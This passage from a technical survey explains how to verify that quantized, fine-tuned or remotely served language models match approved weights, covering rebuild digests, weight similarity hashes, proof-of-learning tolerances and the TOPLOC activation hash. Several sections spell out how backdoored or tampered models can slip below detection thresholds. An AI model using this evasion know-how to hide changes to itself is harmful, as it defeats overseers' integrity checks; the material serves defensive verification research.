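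In a pilot with another Qwen model, Liu and Tsai made four honest rebuilds and got three different files, none of which matched the published one. A verifier who accepted only exact matches to these rebuilds would have rejected the published file, even though it differed from them no more than honest builds differed from each other.

If the digests are inconclusive, the verifier can measure how far the weights moved. Two untampered 4-bit versions of the 1.5-billion-weight model differed in 0.22% of their weights, by a median of 1.4% of the standard deviation of the weights in the same tensor. Tampering with a stored code moves the weight by at least one full step, which was typically about 27% of a standard deviation. Liu and Tsai therefore counted the weights that had moved by more than 10% of a standard deviation.

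Honest rebuilds also contain some weights that move this far, with their share ranging from 0.018% to 0.19% across five pairs of environments. A verifier who does not know which environment the publisher used has to allow for the pair with the largest share, so Liu and Tsai set the alarm threshold at 0.19%. This threshold caught every simulated attack that changed 0.2% or more of the weights at random positions. An attacker who stayed below it could change up to about two million of the model's 1.1 billion 4-bit weights without setting off the alarm.

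The floor depends on how many environments the verifier has to allow. If the verifier knows that the difference comes from the pair of environments with the least variation between them, the floor drops to about 0.02%, or some 200,000 weights. Adding a compiler or processor to the permitted list can raise the floor but never lower it, because it can only add to the honest variation. The verifier has to choose a threshold, as with a similarity hash.

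The 0.2% figure comes from one family of models and only five pairs of environments, and it applies to changes scattered at random. Liu and Tsai showed that a much smaller change aimed at a particular behaviour can stay below the floor. They recommend exact rebuilding as a defence rather than the statistic.

### What each remedy would prove

The simplest remedy is for whoever quantized the model to sign the result with the same tools developers use for original weights. The clinic's engineers could then confirm that the file came from that person and that nobody had altered it since, but not that it was made from the developer's weights. A dishonest volunteer can sign a backdoored file, and the developer's signature on the original does not cover the copy.

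To link the quantized file to the signed weights, the person who quantizes the model would sign a list of all the inputs: the digest of the full-precision weights, the recipe, the calibration data, the other components and the build environment. Anyone who can recreate that environment can then repeat the quantization and compare digests. A match proves that the file was made from the listed inputs, but not that those inputs are harmless. The person who quantizes the model often supplies several of them, including the importance matrix and the 16-bit conversion of the developer's weights. An outsider can sometimes check the conversion too. Liu and Tsai reproduced the 16-bit weights exactly from the developer's own checkpoint in the one case they tried.

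Turning off fused arithmetic makes the comparison easier, because honest rebuilders with different computers get the same result and a mismatch again means that something is wrong. It does not prove anything about a file by itself. Liu and Tsai measured its effect on perplexity, which shows how well a model predicts text (lower is better). With fused arithmetic turned off, the perplexity of a 4-bit model rose from 10.744 to 10.750. This 0.06% increase is too small to distinguish from chance, but they tested only one model in one format on one collection of text. The developers of llama.cpp had not made the setting the default by September 2026.

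Publishers would still have to state the software version and the setting, and processors can produce different results for other reasons, as the zero-filled blocks show. But with the setting fixed and the inputs listed, a verifier can check a file with a single hash comparison.

Most users would not have to do this work themselves. Liu and Tsai suggest that independent rebuilders publish signed results in an append-only log like the one Sigstore keeps for signatures. One honest rebuilder would be enough to expose a file that does not match its stated inputs.

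A user might hope to save effort by rebuilding only part of the file and checking it against a hash tree. Suppose the file has N super-blocks, an attacker has altered m of them, and the user rebuilds k at random. The chance of finding at least one altered block is

P = 1 − C(N − m, k) / C(N, k) ≥ 1 − e^(−km/N)

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k blocks from n. A model with 7 billion weights has about 27 million super-blocks. If the attacker has altered 100 of them, the user has to rebuild about 810,000, or 3% of the file, for a 95% chance of finding one. If the attacker has altered only one, the user has to rebuild 95% of the file. The user also needs the authentic full-precision weights for every block in the sample. If the developer signed a single digest of the whole file, checking those weights means downloading all 14 gigabytes. Liu and Tsai therefore prefer a full rebuild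 wherever one is possible.

Even a full rebuild only shows that someone quantized the stated weights faithfully. An attacker can prepare full-precision weights that misbehave only after quantization, and an honest rebuild would then reproduce the harmful file exactly.

Faithful quantization can also ruin a model without any attacker. The five Ollama files that Patodiya matched tensor for tensor solved none of the 164 programming problems in a standard test. Four of them were the same 3-billion-weight Qwen model at different compression levels. When Patodiya quantized that model again with an importance matrix, the versions at three of the four levels solved between 76 and 113 problems. A smaller model from the same family still worked after quantization without calibration, so that recipe is not always harmful.

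## Similarity hashes of model weights

Liu and Tsai had to compare two files weight by weight to judge how much a quantized copy differed from an honest rebuild. A similarity hash of the weights allows a rougher comparison from only two short digests, so the person checking does not need the reference weights.

Most of these hashes come from research on detecting stolen models. Operators of websites that host many thousands of models want to notice when someone uploads another person's model under a new name. The thief can defeat an exact hash by changing one bit. A similarity hash should still match after the thief has fine-tuned the model or pruned it (set its smallest weights to zero). An auditor could use the same digests to check whether a provider has changed an approved model, but would usually want a fine-tuned copy to fail the check.

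Chen, Zhou and colleagues (2023), in *Perceptual Hashing of Deep Convolutional Neural Networks for Model Copy Detection*, describe what they believe to be the first such hash for neural networks. Chen circulated an early version in 2021. The term "perceptual hash" comes from image search, where the digest should stay nearly the same as long as the picture looks the same. Their method takes the most important weights of a convolutional network, a type used mostly for images, and cuts them into segments. It then tests how closely the weights in each segment follow a normal distribution and turns the results into bits.

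In 2022 Xiong and colleagues replaced the statistical test with a trained neural network. They also used two hashes, one to recognise copies and another, computed block by block, to locate tampering.

### A hash built from skewness and kurtosis

Yang and Chen (2025), in *Lightweight CNN Model Hashing with Higher-Order Statistics and Chaotic Mapping*, returned to hand-chosen statistics, because training a network to compute hashes takes a large collection of models. They also wanted to avoid the assumption that weights roughly follow a normal distribution, which holds only for some ways of training. Their hash works in five steps:

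1. The software ranks all weights by absolute value and keeps the largest sixteenth, since small weights usually matter less to the output.
2. It joins the remaining weights of all layers into one list and cuts the list into equal segments.
3. It computes two statistics for each segment. Skewness shows whether the weights lean to one side of their average, and kurtosis rises when a few of them lie far from the rest.
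4. It adds 21 numbers that describe the architecture: a score for the number of convolutional layers, and the share of the weights in each of the first 20.
5. It rescales every number, rounds it to one of a fixed set of levels and writes the level in binary. The whole digest has 484 bits.

For a segment of n weights with average μ and standard deviation σ, the statistics are

skewness = (1/n) Σ ((xᵢ − μ)/σ)³

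kurtosis = (1/n) Σ ((xᵢ − μ)/σ)⁴

Both are averages over the whole segment, so many small changes in different directions largely cancel out. This keeps the digest stable when someone fine-tunes the model.

A secret key then flips some of the bits, so a thief cannot compute the digest and adjust the model until it no longer matches. The key flips the same positions in every digest, which leaves the distances between digests unchanged.

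To compare two models, the software calculates the normalized Hamming distance, the share of bits that differ, separately for the statistics and the architecture. The overall distance is

D = 0.8 × D(statistics) + 0.2 × D(architecture)

and the models count as copies if D is below 0.32, a threshold that Yang and Chen took over from Chen and colleagues.

D is only a rough measure of how much the weights have changed. Suppose each statistic gets 4 bits in ordinary binary, which allows 16 levels. A rise from 0.49 to 0.51 moves the statistic from level 7 (0111) to level 8 (1000), which flips all four bits. A larger rise, from 0.51 to 0.56, stays within level 8 and flips none.

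Yang and Chen tested the hash on eight image-recognition networks:

| Pair of models | Distance D |
|---|---|
| The same network twice | about 0 |
| A network and a copy fine-tuned on a different set of images | below 0.32 |
| A network and a copy with less than 70% of its weights pruned | below 0.32 |
| Two networks with different architectures | 0.35 to 0.51 |

The threshold separates the copies from the unrelated networks, but the closest unrelated pair is only 0.03 above it. The networks in every unrelated pair also had different architectures, which makes them easier to tell apart. If two independently trained networks share an architecture, the second part of D is zero, and their statistics must differ in more than 40% of the bits to reach 0.32. Yang and Chen don't report testing such pairs.

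Another of their results suggests this is a real problem. They trained "student" networks with the same architecture as the original to imitate its outputs, a technique called distillation, and the hash matched every student to its original. They count this as a success, since a thief could use distillation to copy a model. But they don't report whether the students started from fresh random weights. If they did, the hashes may have matched because of the shared architecture and training method rather than the particular weights.

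Yang and Chen's hash did much better in these tests than the one by Chen and colleagues, which recognised none of the fine-tuned copies. However, Yang and Chen had deliberately trained the networks in a way that violates the older hash's assumption about normal distributions. The older hash did better on a different kind of model.

### Hashes that include the architecture or look for extreme weights

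Liu, Chen and colleagues, in *Graph-Embedded Structure-Aware Perceptual Hashing for Neural Network Protection and Piracy Detection* (2025), went further in using the architecture, because Xiong's hash often mistook unrelated models for copies. They trained one network to summarise a model's weights and another to summarise a graph of its layers and connections. A final layer merges the two summaries into a digest of 100 values. Training minimises

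D(copy, original) − D(other model, original)

which pulls the digests of a model and its altered copies together and pushes those of different models apart. Here D is the mean squared difference between two digests. Liu and colleagues call the digest a 100-bit hash, but the mean squared difference between two strings of bits cannot exceed 1, and they report distances of up to 374. The values they compared therefore cannot be bits, and their distances are on a different scale from Yang and Chen's.

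With a threshold of 0.1, the hash matched every fine-tuned and pruned copy to its original, and the largest distance was 0.02. It wrongly matched 2.69% of 1,000 randomly chosen pairs of different models, compared with 9.5% for Xiong's method.

*LoRA-Hash* (He, Chen and colleagues, 2026) introduces a hash for LoRA adapters. An adapter is a small add-on that changes what a large model produces without altering the model's own file. It consists of pairs of small matrices, A and B, whose product B × A is added to a layer's weights when the model runs. People share many adapters for image generators, for example to draw a certain character or style.

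Most entries of B × A are close to zero, and a few are very large. When He and colleagues removed many of the small entries, the images hardly changed, but removing a tiny fraction of the largest ones ruined them, so their hash uses only the extremes. It multiplies the matrices, standardises each layer, joins the results into one list and cuts the list into N + 1 segments. It then compares the maximum of each segment with that of the next and writes 1 if the first is larger and 0 otherwise. It does the same with the minima, which gives 2N bits in total.

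If four segments have the maxima 3.1, 5.0, 4.2 and 4.6, the bits are 0, 1 and 0. A little noise may turn 4.2 into 4.3, but the order of the maxima stays the same, and so do the bits. Doubling every weight doesn't change the bits either.

He and colleagues derive the threshold from a formula. They assume that each bit of two unrelated adapters differs with probability one half, like a coin toss. If a digest has L bits and the threshold is τ, the chance of a false match is then approximately

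Φ((τ − 0.5) / √(1/(4L)))

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. For L = 128 and τ = 0.04, this is far below one in a million. The real rate is higher, as He and colleagues acknowledge, because adapters for the same image generator share patterns. Neighbouring bits also depend on a common segment, so they are not independent coin tosses.

For their experiments, they took 500 real adapters and made 11 altered copies of each. They set every hash's threshold so that only 0.1% of unrelated adapters matched, and counted the altered copies that it recognised. They also ran a stress test, in which the adapters were harder to tell apart:

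| Hash | Copies recognised among unrelated adapters | Copies recognised in the stress test |
|---|---|---|
| LoRA-Hash | 99.4% | 50.6% |
| SimHash | 88.2% | 38.2% |
| Normal test statistics (Chen and colleagues) | 87.5% | 49.4% |
| Graph-based hash (Liu and colleagues) | 70.5% | 26.5% |
| Skewness and kurtosis (Yang and Chen) | 23.3% | 31.3% |

LoRA-Hash clearly performs best in the first test, but in the second it barely beats the hash based on normal test statistics. The alterations included adding noise, pruning, and rewriting the matrices in mathematically equivalent forms. They did not include fine-tuning, because He and colleagues assume that the thief will not pay for it. The poor result for Yang and Chen's hash is consistent with the doubt about models that share an architecture, although they designed it for complete networks, not adapters.

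### Comparing the weights without a digest

A digest discards nearly all the information in the weights. *AWM* (Zeng, Chen and colleagues, 2026) compares the weight matrices of two language models directly instead of using a digest, which makes some disguises easier to undo. For example, a thief can reorder a model's internal units, which moves the weights to new positions without changing what the model computes. To undo this, AWM solves a linear assignment problem, which means finding the one-to-one pairing of the two models' units with the greatest total similarity. It then scores the similarity of the matrices using centered kernel alignment.

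Zeng and colleagues tested AWM on 60 pairs of related models and 90 pairs of unrelated ones, and it classified all 150 correctly. Developers had changed some of the related models heavily, through long further training, reinforcement learning, pruning or the addition of image input. The comparison took less than 30 seconds on one consumer GPU. However, with only 90 unrelated pairs, a perfect result is still compatible with a false-match rate of about 3%, assuming the pairs are independent.

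AWM needs both sets of weights. A provider that keeps its weights secret could publish a digest for the clinic's auditor, but it would have to give the weights to someone for an AWM comparison.

### Why one threshold cannot serve both purposes

Sun, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *Deep Intellectual Property Protection*, a survey of ways to protect models, distinguish two purposes that call for opposite properties. To prove ownership, an identifier has to survive changes to the model. To verify integrity, it usually has to be fragile. The table shows what this means for four kinds of change to an approved model. The distances come from the tests by Liu and colleagues, who used random noise to simulate tampering:

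| Change | Result wanted for copy detection | Result wanted for an integrity check | Distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Format conversion that keeps every weight | match | pass | 0, since the weights are the same |
| Pruning | match | alarm, unless approved | up to 0.013 |
| Fine-tuning | match | alarm, unless approved | up to 0.02 |
| Malicious edit (noise in 1% of the weights) | match | alarm | up to 0.04 |

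All four changes stay below the 0.1 threshold, so it works for copy detection but not for an integrity check.

A lower threshold does not solve the problem. At one noise level (a standard deviation of 0.05, applied to 1% of the weights), tampering moved the digest by less than 0.005 in all 700 trials, while fine-tuning moved it by as much as 0.02. A threshold that accepts all the fine-tuned copies therefore also accepts all of these tampered copies.

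If the auditor allows no difference at all, so that every approved fine-tune needs a new reference digest, an exact hash of the loaded weights is the better tool, because a similarity hash can miss changes. LoRA-Hash is an extreme example. A 128-bit digest depends on the maxima and minima of 65 segments, which is at most 130 entries. An attacker can edit the other entries without changing the digest, as long as none of them becomes a new maximum or minimum and the layers' averages and spreads barely move.

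Random noise is also a poor substitute for a real attack. An attacker can plant a backdoor by fine-tuning the model on harmful examples, which may change the weights about as much as a legitimate fine-tune on new medical guidelines.

Liu and colleagues hope their hash will also stop attackers from passing off a backdoored model as an approved one. It makes this harder if the backdoored model has a different architecture. But the hash is meant to match tampered copies of a model, so a backdoored copy of the approved model would pass.

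### Hashing the weights block by block

Yang and Chen, like Xiong, use a second hash to locate tampering. They divide the weights into 450 blocks (100 for the two smallest networks) and average each one. They feed each average into a chaotic map, a formula that turns a tiny difference in the starting value into a large one when applied repeatedly. After 100 rounds, they keep the sign and first four digits of the result. This takes 17 bits per block, or just under a kilobyte for 450 blocks.

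When Yang and Chen added random noise to between 10% and 50% of the blocks, this hash identified at least 99.6% of the altered blocks. Without the chaotic map, it identified between 31% and 95% of them.

Random noise is an easy test for a hash of averages, though, because it almost always shifts the average. If an attacker swaps two weights within a block, the network computes something different but the average stays the same, apart from rounding. The chaotic map can also cause false alarms, because it amplifies harmless rounding differences when someone computes the average on another machine. A SHA-256 digest of each block would catch the swap and avoid these false alarms, and 450 digests take up only 14 kilobytes.

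Like Sentry's per-layer digests, block-by-block digests help when the provider fine-tunes only some layers and says which. But fine-tuning often changes every layer, so all the blocks differ. An attacker may also hide an edit in the layers the provider was allowed to change. The digests show where the weights have changed but not whether the change is harmful.

*Semi-fragile neural network watermarking for content authentication and tampering localization* (Yuan, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) describes a watermark, a hidden mark that the developer places in the model, which is meant to survive normal modification but break under malicious tampering. This requires the two kinds of change to affect the weights differently, and an attacker can avoid that difference by fine-tuning the model in the usual way.

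### Which methods have a proven guarantee

SimHash is the only hash in these comparisons with a proven LSH guarantee. Charikar's result gives the exact probability that a bit differs for any angle between two weight vectors. The thresholds for the skewness-and-kurtosis hash, the normal test statistics and the graph-based hash are empirical, as is AWM's perfect score. The thresholds worked on the models the researchers collected, but a new architecture or training method may need a different threshold.

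An LSH guarantee must limit false matches and give a probability that an altered copy will still match. LoRA-Hash's formula does only the first, and only if the coin-toss assumption holds.

SimHash recognised only 32% of the adapters that He and colleagues had altered by reducing the rank of the matrices, while LoRA-Hash recognised all of them. SimHash's proven guarantee concerns the angle between the weights, and an alteration can presumably change that angle a lot while the generated images still look alike.

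As with any LSH, the guarantee also fails once an attacker knows the random draw. If a model has a million weights and its SimHash digest has 256 bits, the attacker can move the weights in at least 999,744 independent directions without changing any of the projections. Keeping the random vectors secret prevents this attack, but then outsiders cannot compute the digest.

### Comparing checkpoints from repeated training

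When Li repeated the training of a Pythia model, the weights came close to the published ones but never matched them exactly. A verifier who repeats parts of a developer's training faces the same problem, and can either allow for small differences or try to remove them.

Jia and colleagues (2021), in *Proof-of-Learning*, allow for small differences between weights. The developer saves checkpoints during training. The verifier loads one, repeats the training up to the next, and measures the distance between the resulting weights and the developer's saved checkpoint. Because of rounding, there will be some distance between them even if the developer is honest. *Towards a Re-evaluation of Data Forging Attacks in Practice* (2024) defines this reproduction error, ε, as the largest distance found between repeated computations of the same checkpoint, and notes that an error of exactly zero is possible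 but unlikely.

*Proof-of-Learning is Currently More Broken Than You Think* (2022) is mainly about weaknesses of the scheme, but also explains how the verifier sets the tolerance δ:

ε < δ ≪ d_ref

The reference distance, d_ref, is the distance between the final weights of two full training runs that differ only in their random choices. A tolerance above ε but far below d_ref accepts honest developers and rejects weights from a separate training run. In tests on image-recognition networks, Jia and colleagues found that ε stayed well below d_ref when the developer saved a checkpoint about once per pass through the training data.

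*SciCheck* (2026) uses a tolerance that takes into account how far the weights move in each stretch of training. If w is the starting checkpoint, w′ the developer's claimed result and ŵ the verifier's result, the error is

e = ‖ŵ − w′‖ / ‖ŵ − w‖

The verifier measures e on stretches of their own honest training. The tolerance is the largest of these errors multiplied by a safety margin, with a fixed minimum in case the errors are very small. Suppose the largest honest error is 0.001 and the margin is 3, so the tolerance is 0.003. If the weights move by a distance of 2 during a stretch and the developer's result is 0.004 away from the verifier's, e is 0.002 and the stretch passes. A developer who skips the stretch and submits the starting weights gets an e of 1.

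Both methods compare full sets of weights, so the developer has to store the checkpoints and give the verifier the ones it wants to check. Digests would be much smaller, but exact digests would not match. Jia and colleagues therefore suggested LSH as a possible extension, along with fuzzy extractors, which derive the same code from slightly different inputs.

In the definition of LSH, r would be the largest honest error and cr the smallest distance that the verifier wants to reject. Suppose honest reruns rotate the weight vector by at most 0.2 degrees, as in Li's closest attempt, and falsified training rotates it by at least 5 degrees. If the verifier uses a 256-bit SimHash and accepts up to 2 differing bits, at most 0.3% of honest reruns fail and at most 2.6% of falsified runs pass.

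These error rates depend on falsified results being far from the correct one, which is often untrue over a short stretch of training. If honest training turns the weights by only 1 degree, a developer who skips it is 1 degree from the correct result and passes about 83% of the time. Hashing the change in the weights, ŵ − w, would work better, because a made-up change would usually be at nearly a right angle to the real one. SciCheck similarly divides by the distance moved.

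*DePoL* (Xu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) has several participants repeat the same training and compares their results with a fuzzy match that allows for reproduction errors. A slower backup procedure protects honest trainers from wrongful rejection, and Xu and colleagues report no such rejections in their tests. The fuzzy match therefore does not need to be right about every honest trainer, but it can still accept a falsified result within its tolerance.

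The alternative is to make repeated training produce identical bits. Jia and colleagues tried deterministic operations, but these slowed training considerably, lowered accuracy by more than one percentage point and still left a significant error. *Optimistic Verifiable Training by Controlling Hardware Nondeterminism* (2024) describes computing with extra precision and then rounding the results, which removes the differences between machines. Ordinary hashes in a Merkle tree are then enough to compare checkpoints. The experiments covered the full training of an image-recognition network with 23 million weights and the fine-tuning of a language model with 117 million, both small by current standards.

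With exact hashes, two parties who disagree about the result can also find the first step at which their training diverged. In *Verde* (2025), each party hashes N checkpoints. A referee finds the first pair of digests that differ, and the parties repeat only the stretch before it, now with N checkpoints inside that stretch. They continue until the stretch is a single step. In total, each party repeats

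1/N + 1/N² + 1/N³ + …

of the original training, which is about 11% for N = 10. The referee handles only digests until the last step.

This search depends on identical bits, because otherwise the first mismatch might be a harmless rounding difference. The AI company Gensyn, which developed Verde, uses its own software library to produce identical bits on different kinds of hardware. Gensyn's *Verde*, an overview of the system, criticises tolerance-based methods such as proof-of-learning for sacrificing strong security guarantees for efficiency. Gensyn is promoting its own product, but the criticism has a basis, because a developer who knows the tolerance can alter each checkpoint by slightly less than it allows.

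## Hashing what a model computes while it runs

A customer of a remote service cannot hash the model's weights. If the clinic pays a provider to run the model, it only sends and receives text, and the weights stay on the provider's machines. A digest that the provider published would not show which model answered the patients. *TOPLOC* (Ong, Di Ferrante and colleagues, 2025) lists reasons why a provider might quietly change what it runs. Lower precision cuts costs, further training can introduce a bias, and a hidden instruction ahead of each question can steer the answers.

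The provider can instead hash activations, the numbers a model computes while producing an answer, and send a digest of some of them with each answer. A verifier who holds the reference weights runs the same question and answer through them and checks whether the results fit the digest. The activations change if the provider substitutes weights that take less compute to run, or if it adds a hidden instruction, which a hash of the weights would not reveal.

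Cryptographic proofs of correct computation also exist, but they are far too slow for this purpose. Ong and colleagues estimate that one such system would need about 23 days to prove that a model with 13 billion weights correctly computed a 2,000-token answer (tokens are words or parts of words), and 18 days to check the proof.

### Why exact hashes of activations usually fail

An exact hash would work if the provider and the verifier computed identical numbers. Usually they don't, because computers round after each addition, so the order of the additions affects the result. Suppose a machine keeps three significant digits and adds 100, 0.4 and 0.4. If it starts with 100, each 0.4 is lost to rounding and the total is 100. If it adds the small numbers first, it gets 100.8, which rounds to 101.

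Different GPU models add numbers in different orders, and so do different kernels, the small programs that carry out each operation on a GPU. Several kernels exist for attention, the step in which a model combines information from different tokens, and an honest provider may use any of them. Splitting a layer across several GPUs also changes the order.

Batching is harder to control. Providers process several customers' requests together, and the software splits up long sums differently for different batch sizes, so the rounding in the clinic's answer depends on how many other people are using the service at the time.

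Chu, Zhou and Zhang (2026), in *MarginGate*, measured how often batching changes a token. They ran five open models at temperature zero, a setting at which the model always picks the token with the highest score, so there is no deliberate randomness. They compared each request in a larger batch with a reference run that does not depend on the batch. They counted only up to the first difference, because after that the two texts continue differently anyway. MATH500 and GSM8K contain mathematics problems, and HumanEval contains programming problems:

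| Problems | Llama-3.1-8B | Llama-3.2-1B | Qwen2.5-14B | Qwen2.5-7B | DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATH500 | 0.48% | 0.36% | 0.47% | 0.67% | 1.16% |
| GSM8K | 0.32% | 0.45% | 0.61% | 0.86% | 1.02% |
| HumanEval | 0.51% | 0.59% | 0.84% | 1.27% | 1.09% |

These low per-token rates add up over a whole answer. At 0.48%, a 200-token answer has about a 62% chance of containing at least one changed token, if the changes are independent. *DiFR* (Karvonen, Reuter and colleagues, 2025) cites a test in which 1,000 identical requests to a Qwen model with 235 billion weights produced 80 different answers, also at temperature zero.

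Tokens tend to change where the two highest scores are nearly tied, because a tiny rounding difference can reverse their order. With Llama-3.1-8B, the reference run's token was among the batched run's top two in 94% of cases and among its top three in all of them.

Activations differ between runs far more often than tokens do. Chu and colleagues tracked the keys and values, which are intermediate results that a model stores for use with later tokens, and found that they deviated slightly from the reference run even before the first token changed. An exact hash of them would therefore not match even while the two runs were still producing the same text.

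A verifier who has the same hardware and software as the original run and knows the shape of the batch could use an exact hash. *LLM-42* (2026) points out that the kernels give the same result every time for the same input, and that the results look random only because the batch varies. *Bit-Exact AI Inference Verification Without Performance Tradeoffs* (2026) reports measurements that support this for two common programs on NVIDIA GPUs, except for a rarely used type of operation.

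A provider can also run the model so that its results don't depend on the batch. According to *Vosti* (2026), the serving programs vLLM and SGLang and the AI company DeepSeek have all introduced modes that do this. *EigenAI* (2026) describes a system that gave identical results on two machines with H100 GPUs, even when the batch size varied by 20%, and took only 1.8% longer. But the results on an H100 did not match those on an older A100, so the verifier would need the same type of GPU as the provider.

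Other remedies are slower. LLM-42's method recomputes every token in a fixed way and corrects any that changed. In Chu and colleagues' tests with Llama-3.1-8B, this added 65% to the running time, while their own method, which rechecks only tokens where the second choice scored almost as high, added 29%.

### How TOPLOC encodes and checks activations

A verifier with different hardware needs a hash that tolerates rounding differences. TOPLOC, the method that Ong and colleagues developed at the company Prime Intellect, hashes the last hidden state. This is the list of numbers that comes out of the model's final layer, from which the model calculates the scores for the next token. In Llama-3.1-8B the list has 4,096 numbers per token. While generating an answer, the provider does the following:

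1. Every 32 tokens, it picks the 128 values with the largest magnitude and notes their positions.
2. It divides each position by a number m and keeps the remainder. It chooses m so that no two of the 128 positions leave the same remainder.
3. It treats each remainder and its value as a point (x, y) and finds the polynomial that passes through all 128 points.
4. It sends the polynomial's 128 coefficients and m along with the answer.

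The provider uses only the largest values because rounding affects them least. Ong and colleagues compared the hidden states computed during generation with those computed during checking, at the 2,048th token of 2,000 requests to Llama-3.1-8B. Each value has an exponent, which gives its rough size as a power of two. Among the 128 largest values, 99.5% of the exponents matched, compared with 91.5% among all 4,096. Many of the errors in the small values arise when two nearly equal numbers cancel and leave either zero or a tiny remainder, depending on the rounding.

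The polynomial saves space. Each coefficient takes 2 bytes, as does m, so a digest with 128 coefficients takes 258 bytes. Sending the positions and values directly would take 768 bytes, and sending the complete hidden states for 32 tokens would take 262,144 bytes.

As an example of the encoding with three points, suppose the three largest values are 5, 2 and 9, at positions 1, 4 and 6. All arithmetic is modulo 17, which means keeping only the remainder after division by 17. Every result is then a whole number, so the encoding adds no rounding errors. Dividing by a number means multiplying by its inverse. For example, 2 × 9 = 18 leaves a remainder of 1, so dividing by 2 is the same as multiplying by 9.

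Newton's method first calculates the slope between neighbouring points, then the slope between those slopes:

(2 − 5) / (4 − 1) = −1 ≡ 16

(9 − 2) / (6 − 4) = 7/2 ≡ 7 × 9 = 63 ≡ 12

(12 − 16) / (6 − 1) = −4/5 ≡ −4 × 7 = −28 ≡ 6

The sign ≡ means "leaves the same remainder as". The polynomial is

P(x) = 5 + 16(x − 1) + 6(x − 1)(x − 4) ≡ 6x² + 3x + 13

and the provider sends the coefficients 6, 3 and 13.

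The verifier then runs the question and answer through the reference model. The provider had to generate the answer one token at a time, because each token depends on the ones before it. The verifier already has the whole text, so it can process all the tokens in a single pass, which is much faster. This pass produces the verifier's own hidden states, and the verifier finds the largest values in them, as the provider did. It then puts the positions of those values into the provider's polynomial to recover the provider's values at those positions.

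If the verifier also finds its largest values at positions 1, 4 and 6, it calculates P(1) = 22 ≡ 5, P(4) = 121 ≡ 2 and P(6) = 247 ≡ 9. If its value at position 6 is 8 instead of 9, the difference is small and may be due to rounding. If its third value is at position 7 instead of 6, it calculates P(7) = 328 ≡ 5, which is unrelated to any value the provider computed. This can happen even with an honest provider when two values are nearly tied for the last place among the 128 largest.

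Unlike SimHash digests, TOPLOC digests cannot be compared with each other. If the provider's third value had been 8, all three coefficients would have changed, and the polynomial would have been 11x² + 12x + 16. The tolerance for small differences comes from comparing the values after decoding. TOPLOC does not meet the usual definition of a locality-sensitive hash, although Ong and colleagues call it one, because it involves no random draw from a family of functions and no proven probability of a match.

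To compare two values, the verifier looks at how the computer stores them. In bf16, a common 16-bit format, a number has the form

±(1 + mantissa/128) × 2^exponent

where the mantissa is a whole number from 0 to 127. For example, 5.5 is (1 + 48/128) × 2², so its exponent is 2 and its mantissa is 48. The verifier counts how many of the 128 exponents differ. Where they match, it also measures the difference between the mantissas. It rejects the answer if any of these is true:

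- more than 38 exponents differ;
- the mean difference between mantissas is above 10;
- the median difference between mantissas is above 8.

The limit for exponents has to allow for some harmless mismatches, because the smallest possible rounding difference can change an exponent. For example, the largest bf16 number below 4 is 3.984375, which has an exponent of 1, while 4 has an exponent of 2.

### How well TOPLOC separated honest runs from altered ones

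Ong and colleagues tested TOPLOC on Llama-3.1-8B, Gemma-2-9b and Prime Intellect's own INTELLECT-1. For the hardware tests, they generated 512 tokens for each of 400 prompts. The provider and the verifier each used an A100, a consumer RTX 4090 or a pair of 4090s, in every combination. The researchers also combined three attention kernels in the same way. To simulate a dishonest provider, they added hidden instructions to the prompt or swapped the model for another, which in some tests was the larger Llama-3.1-70B. The table shows the worst honest result and the least affected altered result in each group:

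| What the provider changed | Exponents that differ, out of 128 |
|---|---|
| GPU type or number of GPUs | at most 20 |
| Attention kernel | at most 28 |
| Hidden instruction to praise tacos | at least 67 |
| Hidden instruction to avoid homelessness and poverty | at least 74 |
| Hidden instruction to advertise a vitamin mix | at least 95 |
| A different model | at least 125 |

Honest runs had at most 28 mismatches and altered runs had at least 67, so any limit from 28 to 66 classifies every run correctly. The claim of 100% accuracy is based on this. The taco result is impressive because the instruction was only three words long.

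In tests of numerical precision, every answer failed when the provider used bf16 and the verifier used the more precise 32-bit format, because the mantissas differed too much. When the provider used the 32-bit format and the verifier used bf16, every answer passed, which is harmless because the provider computed more precisely than it promised.

The accuracy claim holds only for these changes. Ong and colleagues chose the limits after analysing the error statistics for the honest runs and the precision tests, so the honest runs were bound to pass. Another GPU or kernel might produce more mismatches. Most of the dishonest changes were also large. A different model has different hidden states almost everywhere, so any useful check should detect it.

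Smaller changes fall into the gap between 28 and 67, or below it. Ong and colleagues acknowledge several:

- **8-bit computation.** In preliminary tests they could distinguish it from bf16, but only by a small margin. A reliable check might require the verifier to use the same hardware and attention kernel as the provider.
- **Text from a cheaper model.** In speculative decoding, a small model proposes tokens and the large model checks them. A dishonest provider could skip the check, let the small model write the whole answer and then run the large model over the text once to get valid activations. TOPLOC cannot detect this.
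- **Slight fine-tuning and small edits to the prompt.** These change the largest activations much less and are much harder to detect.

The last limitation matters most for integrity checks. An intruder who fine-tunes the clinic's model to recommend a wrong dose of one drug has little reason to change anything else. On most questions, the altered model would have nearly the same activations as the reference, and its answers would pass. TOPLOC has one advantage over a hash of the weights because it checks the actual conversation. The activations should differ more when a patient asks about that drug, but TOPLOC detects the change only if the verifier checks that answer and the difference exceeds the limits.

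*TensorCommitments* (2026), which presents a competing method, criticises TOPLOC for checking only the largest values of the last layer and for using fixed thresholds tuned to its own taco test. The first objection is weaker than it seems, because the scores for the next token depend on the model only through the last hidden state. The second is not quite fair, because Ong and colleagues say they derived the thresholds from other tests, though they did not show that the thresholds work for subtler attacks.

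Customers can also abuse the tolerance. Some prompts cause unusually large rounding errors, and a customer who finds one could make an honest provider fail the check. Ong and colleagues leave this problem for future work.

### Checking volunteers' work in INTELLECT-2

Prime Intellect used TOPLOC when it trained a language model with 32 billion weights, partly on GPUs that strangers contributed over the internet (Jaghouar, Mattern and colleagues, 2025, *INTELLECT-2*). The contributors' computers solved mathematics and programming problems with the current version of the model, and the company's machines used the solutions to improve it. A contributor could have saved money by using a smaller model, which would have spoiled the training.

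The project checked each new checkpoint with an exact hash. The checkpoint was a 62-gigabyte download that arrived in pieces. After reassembling it, the contributor's computer calculated the SHA-256 digest and compared it with the one from the training machines. Each checkpoint came with its own reference digest, so updates caused no false alarms. The validators checked the solutions with TOPLOC instead, because the solutions came from many kinds of GPU.

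Producing the TOPLOC digests slowed the contributors' computers by only about 1%. The validators checked a random selection of the submitted files, usually within a minute, and contributors did not know in advance which ones. If validators check 10% of files, for example, a contributor who fakes 20 of them has a 12% chance of escaping detection. Contributors who failed a check lost their reward, paid a penalty and could no longer take part.

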